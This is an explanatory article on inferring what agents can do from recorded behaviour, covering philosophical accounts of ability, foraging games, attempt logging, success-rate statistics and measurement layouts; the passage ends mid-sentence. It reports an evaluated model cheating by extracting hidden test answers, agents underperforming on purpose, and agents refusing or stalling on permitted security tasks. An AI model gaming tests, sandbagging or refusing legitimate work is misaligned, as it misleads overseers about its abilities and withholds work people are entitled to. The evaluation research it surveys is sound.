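# Discovering what agents can do by observing them in shared environments

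## What counts as a capability and what observation can show

Capability discovery by observation means working out what an agent can do from a record of what it did. The agent may be a robot, a player in a simulated game, a language model with software tools, or a person. It usually acts beside other agents whose actions change what it can achieve. Work on the problem comes from several fields, including ad hoc teamwork (the study of agents that must cooperate with partners they have never met), automated planning, psychometrics and AI testing. These fields use "capability" in different senses, and the sense chosen affects what an observer may conclude.

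A household robot is tidying a flat with a new human partner, who leaves every heavy box to the robot. She may be unable to lift the boxes, she may be able to but dislike it, or she may be following a sensible plan in which the robot carries while she washes up. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska et al., 2026) starts from a scene much like this one. The explanation matters because it changes who should do which job. A robot that misjudges her ability could leave her a box she can't lift, which then stays where it is, or wrongly assume she can't help and carry everything alone.

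This scene illustrates most of the vocabulary. An agent is anything that chooses actions, so the robot and the partner are both agents. The flat is their shared environment, a world (usually simulated in research) where several agents act and affect each other's results. The robot is also the observer, the person, program or fellow agent that infers capabilities from behaviour. Its evidence is a trajectory, the recorded sequence of the flat's states, along with any visible actions. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its action in each state, and a type is a hypothesis about that rule, such as "she takes the nearest object, whatever it weighs". The goal is the state the agent works towards, here a tidy flat, and a preference ranks the ways of reaching it.

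An attempt is behaviour directed at an outcome, whether or not the outcome follows. A partner who grips a box and strains has attempted to lift it, and she succeeds if the box comes up. An opportunity is a situation in which she could have made an attempt, whether or not she did. She has an opportunity when she walks past a box within reach, but not when she spends the day in another room. In the scene, the partner has had many opportunities but made no attempts, so her success rate at lifting is undefined.

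### Succeeding if one tried

A long-standing philosophical view, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), is that someone has the ability to do a thing if and only if she would do it if she tried. Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* adapts this view to language models. On its account, a model is able to do X when, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across the test questions for it whenever its output is best explained by its being directed at X.

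Applying this to a task X requires a way to generate test cases and a rule for what counts as success. Harding and Sharadin use the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. A tester hands him vases and compares his verdicts with the known facts. The word "reliably" excludes lucky successes. A program that ignored its input and picked every word fragment at random would eventually produce any answer that a good model produces, but it would have hardly any abilities. The trying clause excludes right answers that come about in some other way. Kevin may have seen these vases before and memorised the labels, or he may be sorting shabby vases from well-kept ones in a batch where the forgeries happen to be shabby.

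Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural test for whether a language model is trying to do X, where "trying" implies no will or intention. The output counts as an attempt at X if it changes when a tester changes the part of the input that matters for X, and stays the same when the tester changes only what does not matter. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?". If it is trying to add, its answer should change when 23 is replaced by 24, but not when the question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". If the prompt also tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, the answer will not change with the numbers, so the model was not trying to add. A wrong answer can still be an attempt. The tester discards the outputs that fail this test and scores the rest, but the score is weaker evidence of capability the more outputs are discarded.

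Harding and Sharadin concede that the test has limits. For some abilities, such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant. They also leave open what the test should be for agents that learn by reinforcement (from rewards, by acting in an environment). In the flat, a natural version would be to move a box while the partner walks towards it. If she changes course to follow the box but ignores a change in its colour, she was probably heading for the box.

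Background conditions also matter. For Kevin, these include the lighting, the time he gets and whether he may pick up the vase. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which takes a list of word fragments and gives a score to each possible next fragment. They treat everything around that function as background, including the prompt, the procedure that samples an output from the scores and any filter on the output. A tester who doesn't state these conditions has reported little. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim without its elicitation conditions is only a claim about a testing configuration. It cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, in which the method of elicitation made a larger difference on some tasks than the version of the model.

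### Agents that cannot try

The conditional analysis has a well-known flaw. Keith Lehrer imagined a man with a pathological aversion to small red sweets, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take one from the bowl if he chose to, so the conditional is true of him. But he cannot bring himself to choose it, so in the ordinary sense he is unable to take one. A good golfer who misses an easy putt poses the opposite problem, because she has the ability even though she tried and failed. Requiring only reliable success solves the golfer's case, since one miss barely changes her success rate, but it doesn't solve the case of the man with the sweets.

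Harding and Sharadin face the same problem with fine-tuning, the further training that adjusts a model's behaviour. They argue that training on human preferences lowers how often a model tries to do something, such as produce hate speech, but mostly doesn't change whether it would succeed if it tried. An adversarial prompt can still bring the behaviour out. If the training worked so well that no prompt could ever induce an attempt, it would be natural to say the model had lost the ability, though "if it tried, it would succeed" may still be true. Harding and Sharadin doubt whether that conditional even has a definite truth value in this case. If it does, they can adopt an amendment from Mandelkern and colleagues: an agent can do X if some action is practically available to it such that, if it tried that action, it would do X. No such action is available to the man with the aversion.

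The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "practically available" is itself a notion of ability, which the amendment leaves unexplained. But Harding and Sharadin explain it for language models in a footnote, which says that an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce a text that counts as performing it.

Treating availability as a matter of probability solves this problem, but it blurs the distinction the robot was meant to draw between agents that are unable to act and agents that are extremely unwilling to. This seems tolerable when the unwillingness is complete. A partner who would never lift a box produces the same observations as one who cannot, and the robot should plan the same way for both. It is much less tolerable when an agent is unwilling only in the circumstances the observer happened to see.

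### Capability as a limit on what can change

Tisnikar and colleagues define a capability as a hidden constraint on which changes of state an agent can bring about, one that stays the same from task to task. Their definition doesn't mention trying. They write a partner's abilities as a capability vector $c$, a list of yes-or-no entries, one for each ability under consideration. Each possible change from a state $s$ to a state $s'$ has a set of enabling capabilities, and if the partner lacks even one of them, her action leaves the state at $s$. The action remains available to her because it may work in one place and do nothing in another. For example, one of their simulated partners can put objects down in the kitchen but not in the bedroom.

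Goals and preferences enter separately, through the rewards. Capabilities determine which courses of action are feasible, and preferences help explain which of these a partner takes. This separation is useful because an observer can reuse the capability vector in the next task. It also creates a problem for an observer who sees only the states, because a failed lift and a moment of standing still both leave the flat unchanged and so look the same.

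The two definitions differ on aversion and reliability. The engineering definition counts the man with the aversion as able to take a red sweet, because he has every enabling capability for it. The simple conditional also counts him as able, but the amended one does not. In the model of Tisnikar and colleagues, a transition always works or never does, so the vector has no proper entry for a partner who gets four boxes in five off the floor. Psychometrics, the science of mental measurement, can describe her better. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a capability as a hidden property that predicts success once the observer also knows how demanding the task is. It distinguishes capabilities from propensities, which are a model's systematic tendencies to behave in certain ways.

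The largest gap concerns skill at planning. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2021) illustrates this with a Zelda-like video game. A list of keystrokes shows which actions a program has available, but its true capabilities depend on its algorithms for planning and learning. Two programs with the same keystrokes have the same possible transitions, yet one may reach the exit while the other wanders. The test "would succeed if it tried" distinguishes the two programs, whereas a vector of permitted single steps does not. Tisnikar and colleagues can at first ignore this difference because they assume a partner who plans optimally, but that assumption fitted their human players badly.

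For an observer, the most useful definition of a capability is an outcome that an agent would reliably bring about if it tried, under stated conditions. A capability vector is then shorthand that omits the success rates.

### General, latent and undeclared abilities

A trained tennis player standing on the baseline with a racquet and ball has both the general ability to serve and what philosophers call the specific ability, which is the ability to serve on this occasion. Miles from any court, the same player has only the general ability. Observers see only particular occasions, but they nearly always want to list general abilities. A partner with a sprained wrist cannot lift a box today but may still have the general ability to do so. Similarly, a language model behind a perfect output filter cannot deliver a forbidden text to anyone, but Harding and Sharadin hold that the model keeps the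 general ability and only the filtered system lacks it. Which of these two facts matters depends on whether the filter will stay in place.

Researchers who test language models also distinguish latent abilities from absent ones. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) count an ability as latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activations while it runs) can bring it out, and as absent if the model would need explicit training to acquire it. They extracted a "reason step by step" direction from the activations of a 14-billion-parameter model, mapped it into a 7-billion-parameter one, and raised the smaller model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 8.0% to 20.1% without any training. They interpret this as amplifying a latent ability. A sceptic could answer that an imported direction is outside help, so whether the ability was latent depends on which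 background conditions are allowed. Their formal definition is also stricter than Harding and Sharadin's, because it requires performance above a baseline on average over a range of prompts, while Harding and Sharadin require only that the model succeed under some set of conditions. A model that succeeds with one odd prompt out of a hundred may therefore have the capability by Harding and Sharadin's definition but not by the stricter one.

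A stated capability is one that an agent or its developer declares, for instance in an agent card, a published description of what the agent offers to do. The declaration may be false. An implicit capability is one that the agent has but nobody has declared, whether or not its behaviour has shown it. An implicit capability need not be latent, since a partner may carry boxes every day without anyone having declared that it can. A developer may also advertise a latent ability, one that only a special prompt brings out.

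### What each kind of evidence supports

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that anyone who treats a test score as evidence of capability assumes a theory of what capability is. Once capability is defined, the strength of an observation as evidence depends on how probable it would be if the agent had the capability, compared with how probable it would be if the agent lacked it. Suppose a capable partner lifts a heavy box in nine attempts out of ten, and an incapable one does so in one out of ten, through a lucky grip. One success then multiplies the odds that the partner is capable by 9, and three independent successes multiply them by 729.

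Repeated success is therefore the strongest evidence of a capability, provided the conditions vary. Kevin could keep being right about the same hundred vases because he had memorised them. Harding and Sharadin give the example of BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Three crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, largely explained its scores, and it did worse on examples where the rules gave the wrong answer. In a shared environment, a teammate may also have been responsible for the success.

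A single success is weaker evidence, and philosophers disagree about how much it shows. In *Does Success Entail Ability?* (2021), Boylan imagines a stranger who runs into the sea and rides a great wave back to shore. The stranger may be a great surfer or may just have been lucky. Boylan argues that the inference from success to ability has counterexamples, although it is very compelling for past successes. In *Chance, Ability, and Control* (2024), Mandelkern defends the inference and denies that ability requires control. An observer need not settle this dispute, because a capability in the sense of reliable success takes more than one success to establish, whatever "able" means in English. One success does show that the outcome was possible under those conditions, which is a good reason to observe the agent again.

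A failure is weaker evidence against a capability than a success is for it. If having a capability only requires that the agent reliably succeeds in some set of conditions, an observer can establish it by finding one such set, but can rule it out only by checking every set. In the illustration, one clear failed attempt divides the odds that the partner can lift under these conditions by 9. It divides the odds that the partner can lift in general by much less, because a partner who can lift with gloves may well fail without them. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that tests cannot establish an upper limit on what an AI system can do, because there is no principled way to tell whether the testers have drawn out its best performance. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) says this point has become commonplace in the field. An agent may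 also underperform on purpose, so a failure may not reflect a real attempt.

Avoidance is weaker evidence still. Suppose a partner who can move heavy boxes leaves half of those she passes, while one who can't leaves them all. One avoided box then doubles the odds that she is unable. Ten multiply the odds by 1,024 if she decided about each box separately. If she decided at the start that the robot would do the carrying, that one decision explains all ten, so the last nine add no evidence. Avoidance is stronger evidence when it would have taken an able agent extra effort, such as a long detour around a box she could have moved. CE-CM, the inference method of Tisnikar and colleagues, uses such differences between the plans of able and unable partners.

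If the agent had no opportunity to use a capability, its behaviour is equally probable whether or not it has the capability, so observing it does not change the odds. The observer still has to record something. Tisnikar and colleagues compare their method with two simple conventions. One assumes that the partner can do everything, which produces overstated capabilities, ones the agent lacks or has less reliably than listed. The other lists only what the robot has seen the partner do successfully, which leads to missed capabilities, ones the agent has but the list omits. Instead of relying on a convention, the observer can use a probe, a task or situation arranged to settle the question, such as a heavy box placed in the partner's way while the robot is busy elsewhere.

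### Level-based foraging

Level-based foraging is a grid game that replaces the heavy boxes with items that have numeric levels. *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) sets out its rules. Agents move about a rectangular grid and collect items, and every agent and item has a level between 0 and 1. In each time step, an agent either moves one cell north, east, south or west, or chooses the action "load". One or more agents collect an item if they all stand next to it, all choose "load" in the same step, and have levels that add up to at least the item's level. The item then disappears and the team receives a reward of 1. Anything else earns 0. Every agent's level is below that of the highest-level item, so at least one item requires teamwork, and no item's level exceeds the sum of all the agents' levels.

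Researchers vary the set-up. The public implementation that accompanies *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) can restrict what agents see, or require all of them to take part in collecting each item. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses two agents, five items and a nine-by-nine grid, and splits the reward for each item among its collectors in proportion to their levels. An observer who saw those individual rewards could calculate the ratio of two agents' levels from one joint collection. The single team reward in Albrecht and Stone's version does not reveal that ratio.

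Because the rule is exact, observations can be written as inequalities about the agents' levels. If an agent collects an item of level 0.4 alone, its level is at least 0.4. If it tries to load an item of level 0.6 alone and fails, its level is below 0.6. One clean failure is conclusive here, which is never true with real boxes. If two agents collect an item of level 0.8 together, this shows only that their levels add up to at least 0.8. The levels could be 0.5 and 0.3, or 0.1 and 0.7.

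How much an ignored item reveals about an agent's level depends on the agent's type. One of Albrecht and Stone's types heads for the furthest item it can see, whatever the item's level, so the items it ignores reveal nothing about its own level. Another heads for the highest-level item below its own level, or for the highest-level item of all if none is below. Suppose an agent of this second type sees two items, at levels 0.3 and 0.5, and heads for the one at 0.3. Unless this is one of the rare random moves the model allows, the agent's level must be above 0.3 and no higher than 0.5. An observer can infer this before the agent tries to load anything.

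## Recording attempts and estimating success rates

The raw record of a foraging game contains grid positions and actions, but no labels for attempts or opportunities. To estimate how often an agent succeeds, an observer must first divide the record into events and then count them. Choices at either step can change the estimate.

### What to log

A useful log records every opportunity the agent had and, for each one, whether the agent made an attempt, the outcome, the partners present, and the tools and other conditions. The table shows four entries for a foraging agent whose hidden level is 0.5.

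| Opportunity | Attempt | Outcome | Partners loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item of level 0.3 | Yes | Collected | None |
| Item of level 0.6 | Yes | Not collected | None |
| Item of level 0.8 | Yes | Collected | One |
| Item of level 0.4 | No | None | None |

By the rules of the game, the first two entries place the agent's level between 0.3 and 0.6. A log of successes alone would not provide that upper limit. Omitting the partners column would be worse, because the 0.8 item would look like a solo collection and the observer would overestimate the agent's level. The ignored item doesn't count toward the agent's success rate, but it helps show how selective the agent is.

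*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a language-model agent's log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs include the task instructions and the available tools. The execution is the agent's loop of reasoning, tool calls and results. The outputs are the final submission and its grading. The log includes the grader's rubric and decision because graders make mistakes too.

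As a case study, Kirgis and colleagues examined logs from τ-Bench Airline, which tests whether an agent can do customer service for an airline by talking to a simulated customer, looking up bookings and following a policy document. Its usual score, here pass^5, is the share of tasks an agent completes in all five tries. The researchers began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and used them to write a checklist of task faults. Two language models applied the checklist to the logs, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. The official answer contradicted the policy in nine, the customer's instructions were ambiguous in eight, and the other eight had database or grading errors.

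Thirteen agents had an average pass^5 of 40.0% on the 25 sound tasks, compared with 20.8% on the full set. Their average on the faulty tasks, most of which gave them no real chance to succeed, was therefore only about 1.6%. But a search that starts from failures is better at finding faults that lower scores than faults that raise them, so 40.0% could be too high.

### Turning states into events

The observer also needs a vocabulary, a list of the kinds of event to look for. If it is too coarse, the observer can miss an ability completely. Suppose a task has five steps and an agent gets each one right 30% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the whole task with probability $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%, so it has a 73% chance of never succeeding in 128 tries. If it never succeeds, an observer who logs only "solved" and "not solved" will find no ability, but logging each step would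 show that the agent can sometimes do all five individually.

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use this arithmetic to explain why abilities can seem to appear suddenly. If training raises the success rate on each step of a five-step task from 30% to 70%, the rate on the whole task rises from 0.24% to 16.8%. They trained language models on single operations in invented algebraic systems and tested them on problems of two to five operations. The product of a model's success rates on the steps correlated with its success rate on whole problems (0.69 to 0.96). Someone who recorded only whole tasks would have seen what looked like a new ability, when existing abilities had improved.

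A coarse vocabulary can also make one kind of failure look like another. In *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) gave a language model further training, and its score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, fell by almost half to 25.14. The outputs showed that the model often gave the correct answer and then kept writing, so its failure to stop had looked like worse reasoning. The training had left out the signal that teaches a model to stop. Restoring that signal, with no other change, raised the score to 66.44, higher than before the further training. The fault would have been obvious if the log had recorded whether the model reached the right answer separately from whether it stopped afterward.

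Very fine vocabularies, by contrast, make each kind of event too rare to count. Li and colleagues compromise by grouping test questions that share the same background information, task type, solving operations and answer format. In the flat, "lifts a heavy box from the floor" is probably about right. "Moves things" wouldn't distinguish boxes from cups, and "lifts the blue box by the window on Tuesday" would have only one entry.

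### Coding an attempt when intention is hidden

An observer who sees only states will miss a partner's failed attempts to lift a box, because the box doesn't move. Every recorded attempt is then a success, so her success rate comes out at 100% however weak she is. The observer can avoid this by logging actions as well as states and by writing down, before looking at the outcomes, which behaviour counts as an attempt. If the partner stops beside a heavy box 20 times, grips it 8 times and lifts it 6 times, her success rate is 75% if gripping counts as an attempt, but 30% if stopping beside the box is enough. When neither rule is clearly right, the observer should report both figures.

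Some simulations avoid the problem by having agents declare their intentions. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) introduced Concordia, a software library in which each agent describes in ordinary language what it wants to do. A separate program, the game master, determines what happens as a result and writes an event statement. If an agent announces that it will lift a piano and the game master rules this out, the log contains both the attempt and the failure. But when a language model plays the game master, the outcome reflects that model's assumptions about pianos as well as the agent's strength.

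Most language-model agents work with real tools and have no game master. Their logs often include written reasoning, which helps, but someone still has to interpret it. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, describe a set of computer-security tasks on which a model did unexpectedly badly. When they read some of the low-scoring logs, they found the agent declining steps it called too dangerous, or drifting to a halt halfway through. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many of these cases, because models refuse in varied language. The researchers therefore had a language model sort each log into one of four categories:

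- the agent earnestly tries to solve the task
- it shows some refusal but goes on to make meaningful progress
- it avoids the task without openly refusing
- it refuses persistently and never attempts the task

Suppose an agent solves 12 of 40 tasks, fails at 18 after an earnest try, and avoids or refuses the other 10. Its success rate is 30% if those 10 count as failures and 40% if they are excluded. The higher figure is closer to how often the agent would succeed if it tried, but it assumes that the agent would have done as well on the 10 tasks it didn't try.

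The coder also needs checking. Dubois and colleagues recommend comparing its labels with human ones on a sample that covers every category, including logs in which it found nothing, since it may have missed cases there. They also suggest making it quote the passage that supports each label, because automated coders sometimes report content that isn't in the log. Before attributing a failure to the agent, they check its environment for faults, such as a missing program or a broken connection. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which tool-use errors accounted for more than half of failed tasks.

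### What counts as success

After coding the attempts, the observer has to decide which outcomes count as successes. An agent may produce the required result in a way the task did not allow. METR (2026) faced this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task disallows, to improve the result. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

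METR summarises results as a 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the estimated time people would need for tasks that the agent completes in half of its attempts. It does not measure how long the agent can run. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored the model's cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
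|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None stated |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure estimates the length of task the model will complete by permitted means, given its present tendency to cheat, while counting it as success estimates the length of task it can get past the grader by any means. Discarding the cheating attempts comes closest to measuring capability, defined as what an agent would bring about if it tried, because a model that copies the answer has not tried to do the task. But this left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why that estimate has such a wide interval.

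Some people would count the cheating as success, arguing that finding an unforeseen shortcut is itself a sign of capability. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a test is meant to predict behaviour elsewhere, and an agent that relied on a leaked answer may fail after a small change to the environment. Their reply seems right for a list of capabilities, as long as the cheating is listed under the correct heading. Finding an answer in a badly secured test environment is a real ability, but a different one from writing the program, so the observer can log both and let the reader choose which to count.

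Kirgis and colleagues also suggest counting suspected shortcuts separately in successful and failed runs. If nearly all the shortcuts occur in failed runs, they have hardly inflated the score.

### How much a count of successes shows

If an agent succeeds $k$ times in $n$ attempts, the obvious estimate of its success rate is $\hat p = k/n$. The familiar 95% interval around this estimate is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

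For 18 successes in 20 attempts it runs from 77% to 103%, which is impossible. For 0 in 20 it has no width at all, as if twenty failures had proved that success could never happen. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that such intervals are unreliable for small samples and recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

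For 18 successes in 20 this gives a range of 70% to 97%.

An agent that has failed every attempt so far may still succeed sometimes, but the number of failures limits how high its success rate is likely to be. If the rate is $p$, the chance of 20 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{20}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives $p = 13.9\%$, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound. The rule of three approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of attempts, which gives 15%. An observer who has watched a partner fail to lift a box 20 times can therefore rule out a 25% success rate with 95% confidence, but not a 10% rate.

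Rare abilities are easy to miss. An ability that works 0.5% of the time has a 9.5% chance of appearing at least once in 20 attempts, and a 99.3% chance in 1,000. But one success doesn't show that the agent is reliable. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 0.0025% to 0.56%, so it almost certainly fails more than 99% of the time.

The success rate that counts as "reliable" is partly a matter of choice. Wang and colleagues treat a model as incapable of solving a problem if its success rate is below about 2.3%, the rule-of-three upper bound after 128 attempts with no successes, and as capable if the rate is at least 12.5%, or one success in eight tries on average. The 12.5% threshold is low for a household robot, but it suits a setting where someone can easily generate eight answers and recognise the right one. Whether a success rate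 is high enough depends on whether the task requires one success or repeated success. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, but only a 0.24% chance of succeeding in all five.

All these calculations assume that attempts are independent and that the success rate stays constant. Twenty failures with the same awkward box are mostly evidence about that box. If a partner improves over a month, her average success rate for the month will understate what she can do by the end. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) checked for such a trend in Melting Pot, a contest in which groups of agents play alongside unfamiliar ones in simulated social situations. Across 26 entries, most of which played 80 episodes of each scenario, scores neither rose nor fell with the episode number.

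### When agents choose their own tasks

An agent's raw success rate depends on which tasks it attempts as well as on its ability. Suppose an agent succeeds in 36 of 40 attempts at easy tasks and 1 of 10 attempts at hard tasks. Its raw success rate is 37 out of 50, or 74%. But it succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, so its expected rate on an even mix of the two is 50%. An equally able agent, with the same rates on easy and hard tasks, would have a raw rate of 26% if it made 10 easy attempts and 40 hard ones.

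In a shared environment, agents usually choose their own tasks and tend to pick ones they expect to complete. One of the foraging types described earlier heads for the highest-level item below its own level, if there is one. An agent of this type never fails when it attempts such items alone, whether its level is 0.2 or 0.9. Its perfect record reflects caution as much as skill, and a higher-level agent that attempts harder items could easily have a worse record.

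Separating easy tasks from hard ones helps only if the observer's categories capture what guided the agent's choice. Suppose half the heavy boxes in the flat have handles. The partner can lift 60% of those with handles and none of those without, and she tries only the ones with handles. An observer who classes them all as "heavy" will record a success rate of 60%, although her rate across all the heavy boxes would be 30%. More observation won't correct the estimate, because she will keep avoiding the boxes without handles.

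This is the main reason for logging opportunities. The agent with 1 success in 10 hard attempts might have had 40 opportunities to attempt a hard task. Its success rate over the 40 would be 2.5% if it would have failed at all of the other 30, and 77.5% if it would have succeeded at all of them. Narrowing that range from the log alone requires an assumption about why the agent passed up those tasks, but an observer who can assign tasks doesn't need one.

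### Estimating ability and difficulty together

With only two grades of difficulty, an observer can calculate a separate rate for each. Real tasks vary continuously, and nobody knows in advance exactly how hard each one is. Item response theory, a family of models from psychometrics, estimates the abilities of the agents and the difficulties of the tasks from the same table of results. In its simplest form, agent $i$ has ability $\theta_i$, task $j$ has difficulty $b_j$, and the probability of success depends only on the difference between them:

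$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-b_j)}}.$$

When ability equals difficulty, the agent succeeds half the time. The success rate is 90% when ability is 2.2 units above difficulty and 10% when it is 2.2 units below. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed successes and failures most probable.

The model places the first agent's ability 2.2 units above the difficulty of the easy tasks and 2.2 below that of the hard ones. If the easy tasks have difficulty 0, the agent's ability is 2.2 and the hard tasks have difficulty 4.4. If a third agent tries only the hard tasks and succeeds at half of them, its ability must be 4.4, which implies a success rate of about 99% on the easy tasks it never attempted. The model correctly ranks this agent above the first, even though its raw success rate is much lower (50% compared with 74%).

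The comparison works because both agents tried the same hard tasks. If the third agent had tried only tasks that nobody else attempted, the observer couldn't tell whether those tasks were easy or the agent was good. The observer must also choose a zero point, since adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the predictions. The model doesn't correct for every kind of selection. If it assigns the same difficulty to all heavy boxes, it will overrate a partner who tries only the ones with handles.

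In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) object that item response theory defines ability and difficulty relative to a population, so adding new agents or tasks can change the estimates for the old ones. This is awkward in AI, where new systems appear often. They wanted a method to describe one agent from its own results.

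### Measurement layouts

Their method, the measurement layout, estimates a task's difficulty from its visible features rather than from other agents' results. The observer lists the demands each task makes and links each one to the ability that meets it. A computer then infers the agent's likely levels of ability from its results, along with any biases and a level of random noise. The observer can also use the same links to predict how the agent will do on a new task.

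Burden and colleagues first applied this to 68 entrants in the Animal-AI Olympics, where agents look for a reward in a simulated 3D arena. They used 69 tasks that varied the reward's size, its distance and its position relative to the agent. Leaving out noise and any preference for left or right, their model is roughly

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(N-d)\times\sigma(V-s).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from item response theory, $N$ is navigation ability and $V$ is visual ability. The demand $d$ is larger when the reward is far away or behind the agent, and $s$ is larger when the reward is smaller. The model multiplies the two terms because excellent navigation can't compensate for failing to see the reward. A single failure on a small, distant reward does not show which ability was lacking. But if the agent reaches large, distant rewards and misses small, near ones, the weakness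 is probably its vision. Burden and colleagues call this kind of inference triangulation.

One entrant, Juohmaru, succeeded in 54% of the tasks and did worse as rewards became smaller and more distant. The model estimated Juohmaru's navigation ability at 2.50 on a scale that ends at 5.3, with a standard deviation of 1.08, so the estimate was rough even with 69 tasks. To test the method's predictions, the researchers repeatedly hid a fifth of the tasks and predicted the results from the rest. For agents with overall success rates between 20% and 70%, these predictions were better than assuming each agent's overall rate for every task.

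Nobody knew the entrants' true abilities, so Burden and colleagues split into two teams for a second study. One team invented 30 agents and simulated their scores on tests of object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. The other team, which did not know how the agents worked, tried to infer their abilities from the scores. It described about 75% of the agents correctly, and did especially well with those that understood object permanence but had one specific weakness, such as poor navigation.

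The method wrongly attributed object permanence to the "fraudsters", agents that passed by following a rule such as going to where the reward was last visible. It also misjudged an agent that had object permanence only in tasks with cups, because the model had no entry for the type of task. For the 13 agents built only from features in the model, the typical error on object permanence was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for all 30 agents. But the error on visual ability was larger for those 13, at 0.24 compared with 0.16. The results depend heavily on whether the person who lists the demands includes the right ones.

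### Layouts in shared environments

Tešić and colleagues applied the method to Melting Pot, where the demands are social. The contest's organisers had labelled each of 51 scenarios with 16 yes-or-no demands, such as reciprocity or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues kept seven, dropping duplicates and demands that did not go with lower scores. Their model predicts an entry's score in scenario $i$ as

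$$\Lambda_i = \prod_j \left[(1-\delta_{ij})\,\rho + \delta_{ij}\,\theta_j\right],$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if the scenario makes demand $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The entry's ability to meet that demand is $\theta_j$, and $\rho$ is a base chance that applies whenever a demand is absent.

The highest-scoring entries had markedly higher base chances, meaning they did well where the scenario made no social demands. Some lower-scoring entries appeared better at reciprocity and following conventions. The organisers reported that the winning team had hand-written a policy for each environment, which fits this pattern. Judged by total score alone, the winner would have seemed to be the best cooperator.

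These profiles are less certain than they look. Tešić et al. describe $\rho$ as the chance of success when no demands are present, but the formula multiplies by $\rho$ once for each absent demand. When all seven are absent, a $\rho$ of 0.9 predicts a score of 0.48. The labels for time pressure, choice of partner and ostracism also occurred in the same scenarios, so an ability listed as coping with time pressure could just as well be coping with either of the other two. The model predicted scores poorly for several entries, which the researchers left out of their analysis of abilities.

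In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) used measurement layouts to predict the scores of language-model agents that haggled, formed coalitions and organised strikes. The layouts predicted scores about as well as linear regression and less well than XGBoost, a general-purpose method that combines many decision trees. For some agents, all three methods did worse than always predicting the agent's average score. An observer who only wants to forecast scores therefore has little reason to use a layout. The advantage of a layout is that it shows which ability an agent seems to lack, but this diagnosis deserves little trust when the layout predicts scores poorly.

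Writing the list of demands takes a lot of work, and more recent research tries to reuse existing tests. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) labels the demands of published benchmarks and derives profiles from results on them. Those profiles describe language models without the memory and tools that a deployed agent has. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) instead builds its profiles from an agent's full trajectories. It reports several scores per agent because two agents that solve the same number of tasks may fail at different ones, which matters when choosing between them for a particular task, such as carrying the boxes.

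## Inferring abilities from the choices agents make

The measurement layouts of Burden and colleagues rely on results, so the observer has to know whether the agent reached the reward. Choices can be evidence of ability before there is a result. For example, a partner who walks past a heavy box to fetch a cushion has neither succeeded nor failed at lifting the box, but if partners who can't lift boxes do this more often than those who can, her choice is evidence that she can't lift it.

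To use such evidence, the observer proposes a hypothesis $h$ about the agent's ability and predicts how an agent with that ability would behave. The observer then compares the prediction with the action $a$ that the agent took, and updates the probability of the hypothesis by Bayes' rule:

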